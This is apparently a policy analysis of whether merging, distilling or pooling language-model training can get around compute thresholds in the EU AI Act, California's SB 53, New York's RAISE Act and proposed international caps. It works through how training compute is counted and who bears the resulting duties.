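Merging helps a developer evade a compute threshold only if the merged model is more capable than any single training run below the threshold could make it, and the rules leave out some of the compute used to produce it. Experiments have answered much of the technical question. The legal question depends on which compute must be added up and who must add it.

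### What the EU counts

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The Article refers only to a "cumulative amount of computation". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate it. They are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This explicitly includes the compute used to train any weights that they merge, average, or use as a starting point instead of random weights.

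The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations with fines since 2 August 2026. A July 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems and left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives later dates for the guidelines but the same indicative cutoff of 10²³ FLOP for calling a model general-purpose.

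The Commission gives no example where several experts share a base. The natural reading is that the base's compute counts once, because the developer performed those operations once. Erben and colleagues recommend the same. Suppose a developer pretrains a base with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fine-tunes eight experts with 2% of that amount each, and merges them. The total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the 10²⁵ threshold, although no single expert exceeds 9.2 × 10²⁴ even with the base included. Counting the base again for each expert would give 7.3 × 10²⁵, seven times the threshold, for a model that is probably only slightly better than its base.

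Close cases like this one will be hard to settle, since the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%.

The Commission excludes some compute from the total. Developers need not count failed experiments, the training of reward models, or the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data. They must count the generation of private synthetic data, including samples they discard. The most important exclusion for evading thresholds is the compute used to train the parent models in distillation. A developer who merges ten models must count the training of all ten, but could distil the same ten into a new model without counting it. This exempts the more effective method, since distillation works better than merging for separately pretrained models.

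Under the EU's rules, the Commission can designate a model because of its capabilities or impact even if its compute is below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, so it could still designate a merged model that turned out far more capable than its compute suggested. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can present benchmark results and other evidence that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but the burden of proof is on the developer.

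### Modifying someone else's model

The EU's obligations fall on a model's provider, roughly the person or organisation that develops it and puts it on the EU market. When a provider merges versions of its own model, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model.

An outsider who modifies a published model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the outsider can neither find out nor estimate that compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a base model that the EU already classes as a systemic risk.

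This test and the cumulative total can give different results. If a base took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an outsider adds 2 × 10²⁴, the modified model has passed 10²⁵. But the outsider added only 22% of the base's compute, less than the one-third that would make them a provider under the rough test, and the base's developer never crossed the threshold. The Commission could still find the change significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

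It is also unclear how the test applies to merging two published models from different developers. Averaging their weights takes very little compute, but training the second model may have taken as much as training the first. The instruction to count the compute behind merged weights suggests that the second model's training counts toward the modification. If so, the person merging them would easily exceed the one-third threshold.

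### California, New York and federal rules

California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

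Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

The definitions don't mention merging. The Attorney General, who enforces the law, could argue that a merge is a material modification and that its compute includes the training of every expert in it. A developer could reply that merging adds only the compute needed to average the weights. The first reading seems more natural when one company makes the experts from its own base, because the company has fine-tuned an earlier model and used the results. It seems less natural when the weights come from several unrelated companies.

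The definition of a frontier developer may matter more. It covers a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on a frontier model to meet the threshold. Suppose someone downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to pretrain and fine-tunes it with 10²³ FLOP. The original run counts towards the model's total, but that person has used only a thousandth of the threshold and so, on the plain wording, is probably not a frontier developer.

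New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute, as well as any model distilled from a frontier model. A March 2026 amendment dropped the cost condition and the distillation clause and adopted California's approach to defining a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's law is therefore likely to share the uncertainty about merging in California's definition.

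President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report on models that used more than 10²⁶ operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards that total. The state definitions may not last either. In their summary of the New York law, the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White describe it as in tension with the Trump Administration's efforts to promote comprehensive federal legislation in place of separate state rules.

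### Lower limits under an international agreement

Some proposals for international agreements set lower compute limits than these laws. An agreement could also prohibit training above the limit instead of attaching duties to it, which would make the definition of a training run as important as the limit itself.

A hypothetical cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be just above the compute used to train Qwen2.5-7B (about 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP), Llama 2 70B and Covenant-72B. If the cap applied to each run separately, ten groups could each train a model with as much compute as Qwen2.5-7B, for a combined 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times the cap. Merging the ten finished models would probably gain them little. But if the groups averaged their models' weights at short intervals from the start of training, they could get a model nearly as good as one trained in a single run with the combined compute.

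To prevent this, an agreement would have to count all the compute whose updates end up in one set of weights, regardless of who owns the processors or where they are. That definition would also cover models merged only once, at the end of training, and nobody would have to decide in advance which kinds of merging work.

Models released before the agreement would be harder to regulate. A cap on new runs would leave anyone free to fine-tune and merge copies of a model that had taken 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain. If the cap also counted the original pretraining, even minimal fine-tuning of such a model would exceed it. A separate limit on further training of existing models would avoid both problems, but negotiators would have to decide whether to apply it to each expert separately or to all the experts in a merge combined.

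### The dispute over thresholds

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, cited Sakana AI's merges in 2024 as one of several reasons why thresholds fail. His main argument is that compute costs money, so developers already want to get the same results with less of it, and a threshold gives them another reason. Ball pointed to a Cohere model that came out a year after the original GPT-4 and outperformed it with roughly one eighteenth as many parameters.

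Ball thinks regulators then have two poor options. If they keep raising the threshold, it covers only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities below it. If they leave it where it is, it gradually covers much of the industry. Ball would stop using thresholds to trigger regulation of models and rely more on existing law, voluntary technical standards and better safety testing, although he accepts that reporting requirements at the frontier could have some use.

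Europe already faces this choice. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold. The Commission had listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but had not committed to an update.

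The merging example is a weak part of Ball's case. Sakana AI's researchers combined models that shared a pretrained base, so their result is evidence that people can reuse pretraining with little compute, but doesn't show that anyone can do without it. Ball also suggested, citing early work at DeepMind, that universities could pool their computing clusters by training one model across several sites. That example has held up better, because developers have since trained models in much this way.

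Harned, a lawyer at the firm Fenwick, found it unclear how a compute threshold would treat a mixture of agents, in which language models read each other's answers before giving their own. Six openly available models combined this way outscored GPT-4o on a test of chat responses, although each was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The models' weights stay separate, so the EU's rule on combined weights wouldn't obviously apply. The models also don't need a shared base, which makes a mixture of agents a harder case for regulators than merging, though it takes more compute to run.

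Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds as a first filter. Regulators would require tests for dangerous capabilities on every model above the threshold and restrict only the models that did badly. Testing every new model, regardless of compute, would be expensive and would hurt small companies most. Other measures, such as the number of users, are available only after a model's release, when it may be too late.

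Some false alarms are acceptable when a compute threshold is used to select models for testing. If a developer merges several separately trained models and their combined training compute exceeds the threshold, tests might show that the merged model is weaker than the originals, and the developer would have lost only the cost of testing. Missing a capable model is more serious, and to catch such models Transformer suggests also covering those with capabilities similar to models above the threshold. Drafts of an earlier California bill did this, though Transformer admits it is "a bit of a fudge".

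Transformer also doubts that companies would hide large training runs, because anyone spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would have to lie to the government and would probably get caught. This argument is persuasive for a single company, but in a pooled run each participant spends much less and may never need to lie, since its own share of the compute can be well below the threshold. Whether the pooled run avoids the threshold then depends on whether the law adds the shares together.

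### Proposals to close the gaps

Pistillo and Villalobos accept compute thresholds and try to fix them. They examine four ways to increase capability without crossing a threshold: fine-tuning, reusing existing models through distillation and similar methods, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute when a model answers. Their proposals for fine-tuning and reuse also apply to merging, which is not one of the four.

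Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning compute only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They wanted to separate disguised retraining from the ordinary fine-tuning that thousands of people do. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, the main public library of models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone.

The figure comes from a scaling law. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that loss has to fall by about 2% before one can be confident that a model has really improved. If loss falls with compute to the power of −0.15, the required increase in compute is

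0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

or about 14.4%, which they rounded up. The result depends heavily on the exponent. With the value of about 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, the same calculation gives 50%. The Commission's one-third rule lies between the two.

Neither exponent describes reinforcement learning well. OpenAI's o1 improved greatly on its likely base model through extra training that probably used less than a tenth of the compute used to train the base. If an outside company had done the same extra training on a published base model, its compute would have fallen below a cutoff of 15% or a third.

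Whether a merge exceeds the cutoff also depends on whether regulators count its experts separately or together. Suppose training a base model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer makes eight experts from it, each using 3% of that compute. Each expert is well under the 15% cutoff, but together they add 24%, which brings the total to 1.12 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above the thresholds in California and New York. Pistillo and Villalobos would apply their cutoff to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate", which suggests adding the experts together, although they seem to have had successive rounds of training in mind.

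Adding up the compute used to fine-tune each expert overstates what the merged model gains, since eight similar experts do not change it eight times as much as one does. Still, this rule is easier to administer than measuring how much of each expert the merged model retains, and it prevents a developer from splitting a large fine-tuning project into pieces to stay below the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that distillation and similar forms of reuse can save a developer up to about 90% of the compute. They proposed that the rules should apply to a model whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, even if nobody released the teacher. New York's original law contained a similar clause before the amendment removed it, and the European Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. Given the relative strength of the two methods, Europe's current rules therefore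 overemphasize merging, and neither Europe's nor New York's overemphasize distillation.

### Five ways of combining training

Whether merging can get around a threshold depends on what the developers share and when they average their weights. The first column of answers below covers general ability beyond what the largest single lineage could provide. The last column also applies to New York, to the extent that its amended definition follows California's.

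| What the developers combine | Can merging add general ability? | Does the EU count the compute? | Does California count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes of their own base, which is below the threshold | A little, usually on the scale of fine-tuning | Yes, the base and all the fine-tuning | Probably, though the law doesn't mention merging |
| Fine-tunes of a published base above the threshold | A little, but the base is already strong | Yes, but the people merging usually have no duties | The original run counts for the model, but probably not for the people merging |
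| Separate pretraining runs, merged once | Not shown for language models, where tested merges were worse than their parents | Yes, every run | Unclear |
| Long branches from a short seed phase | Possible, but not shown for language models | Yes, the seed phase and every branch | The seed phase and a developer's own branch probably count, but other developers' branches may not |
| Copies averaged repeatedly during pretraining | Yes, and close to ordinary training | Yes, the whole run | The whole run counts for the model, but it is unclear who the developer is |

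A developer can do little to evade a threshold by fine-tuning its own base model and merging the results. If the base is far below the threshold, the merged model will be too, in both compute and ability. Near the threshold, how compute is counted can matter, as with the eight experts that raised the total from the base's 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, but the extra ability is small. The main exception would be very large reinforcement learning runs, which can improve a model much more than one would expect from their compute.

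The EU count is stricter than it needs to be for merges of separately pretrained models. Merging ten models trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would produce a total of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold, even if the merged model performed worse than any one of them. Its developers could try to rebut the presumption with test results. A better method for aligning the models' weights might make such merges useful, and the rule would already count them.

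Better evidence would matter most for branches trained from a short seed phase. Suppose eight branches share a seed phase that uses 10% of a total of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and split the rest equally. Each branch then has a lineage of 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold, while the total is four times the threshold. If averaging the branches produced a model close to one trained with the full total, a law that counted only the largest lineage would not cover it. The EU counts the total. California's wording is open to dispute if eight independent companies each train one branch, because each company has modified the seed model only once.

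So far, averaging language-model branches once has worked best after a much longer shared training phase, which leaves less room for evasion. If the shared phase used half of the total training compute, branches that each stayed below the EU threshold could not produce a merged model with a total above 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### When someone else has crossed the threshold

Merging looks most like evasion when the experts come from a powerful base model with published weights. The people merging them may use almost no compute and end up with a model far stronger than any they could have pretrained. But they had nearly all of its general ability as soon as they downloaded the base model, because another developer had already crossed the threshold in pretraining it.

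In principle, the law already applies to a large model before anyone merges it. A provider who puts a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP on the EU market must assess its systemic risks, even if the model has an open-source licence. If the provider has clearly excluded the EU market and another company builds the model into a product there, that company becomes the model's provider and takes on the obligations.

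The Commission leaves the duties with the original provider when a modification uses less than a third of the original model's training compute. Most merges use far less. Training all nine Qwen2.5-7B experts in the merging study by Wang and colleagues took about 0.013% of the base model's compute, roughly 1/2,500 of the cutoff. By contrast, if three quarters of Composer 2's compute really came from Cursor, the company used three times the base model's compute, or nine times the cutoff. The Commission describes its rule as mainly forward-looking, but at least one commercial model appears to have passed the cutoff already.

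California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model once the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Versions with less fine-tuning would have counted as derivatives of the original, a category that also included copies combined with other software. A category like that lets regulators track merges without treating each one as a new frontier model.

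A developer can't withdraw copies of weights it has already released, so controls are most useful before release. Others will fine-tune and merge the model afterwards, so a developer who tests only the released version may underestimate what they can get from it. Testing versions that the developer has fine-tuned for the dangerous tasks would give a better estimate, because merges tend to preserve and combine skills learned through fine-tuning.

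### Who answers for a pooled run

Repeated averaging comes closest to what someone would want for getting past a compute threshold by pooling pretraining, because it can combine many contributions into one large pretraining run. In principle, the total compute is simple to count by adding up the compute used at every site, since all the training feeds into the same weights.

Assigning responsibility is harder. If several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the Commission will usually treat the coordinator as the provider, or sometimes the consortium itself. California's definitions include no equivalent rule. A coordinator that runs the software but owns no processors might deny having "used" the computing power, and each participant could point out that its own share was below 10²⁶. The law groups affiliated companies when it measures revenue, but it defines affiliates by common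 control, and independent participants in an internet training run don't control one another.

Even if a court treated the consortium as a single developer, most of California's heavier duties would apply only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue. The California Legislature accepted this kind of gap deliberately. It wrote in the bill's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might later pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

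Pooled runs are still too small to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or California's of 10²⁶. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the EU threshold and less than a two-hundredth of California's, though it passed the 10²³ cutoff that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. With similar hardware, a run of the same length would need about 360 participants who stayed throughout to reach the EU threshold, and about 3,600 to reach California's.

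A run that recruits hundreds of participants over the internet would also be hard to keep secret. A few well-equipped organisations could be more discreet. Rules based on large data centres might not cover them, because repeated averaging works over much slower connections than ordinary training requires. For example, according to Harned, Executive Order 14110's reporting rule for computing clusters covered single data centres with very fast internal networks and enough total computing power. SB 1047 kept the speed and power conditions but dropped the requirement that all the processors be in one data centre.
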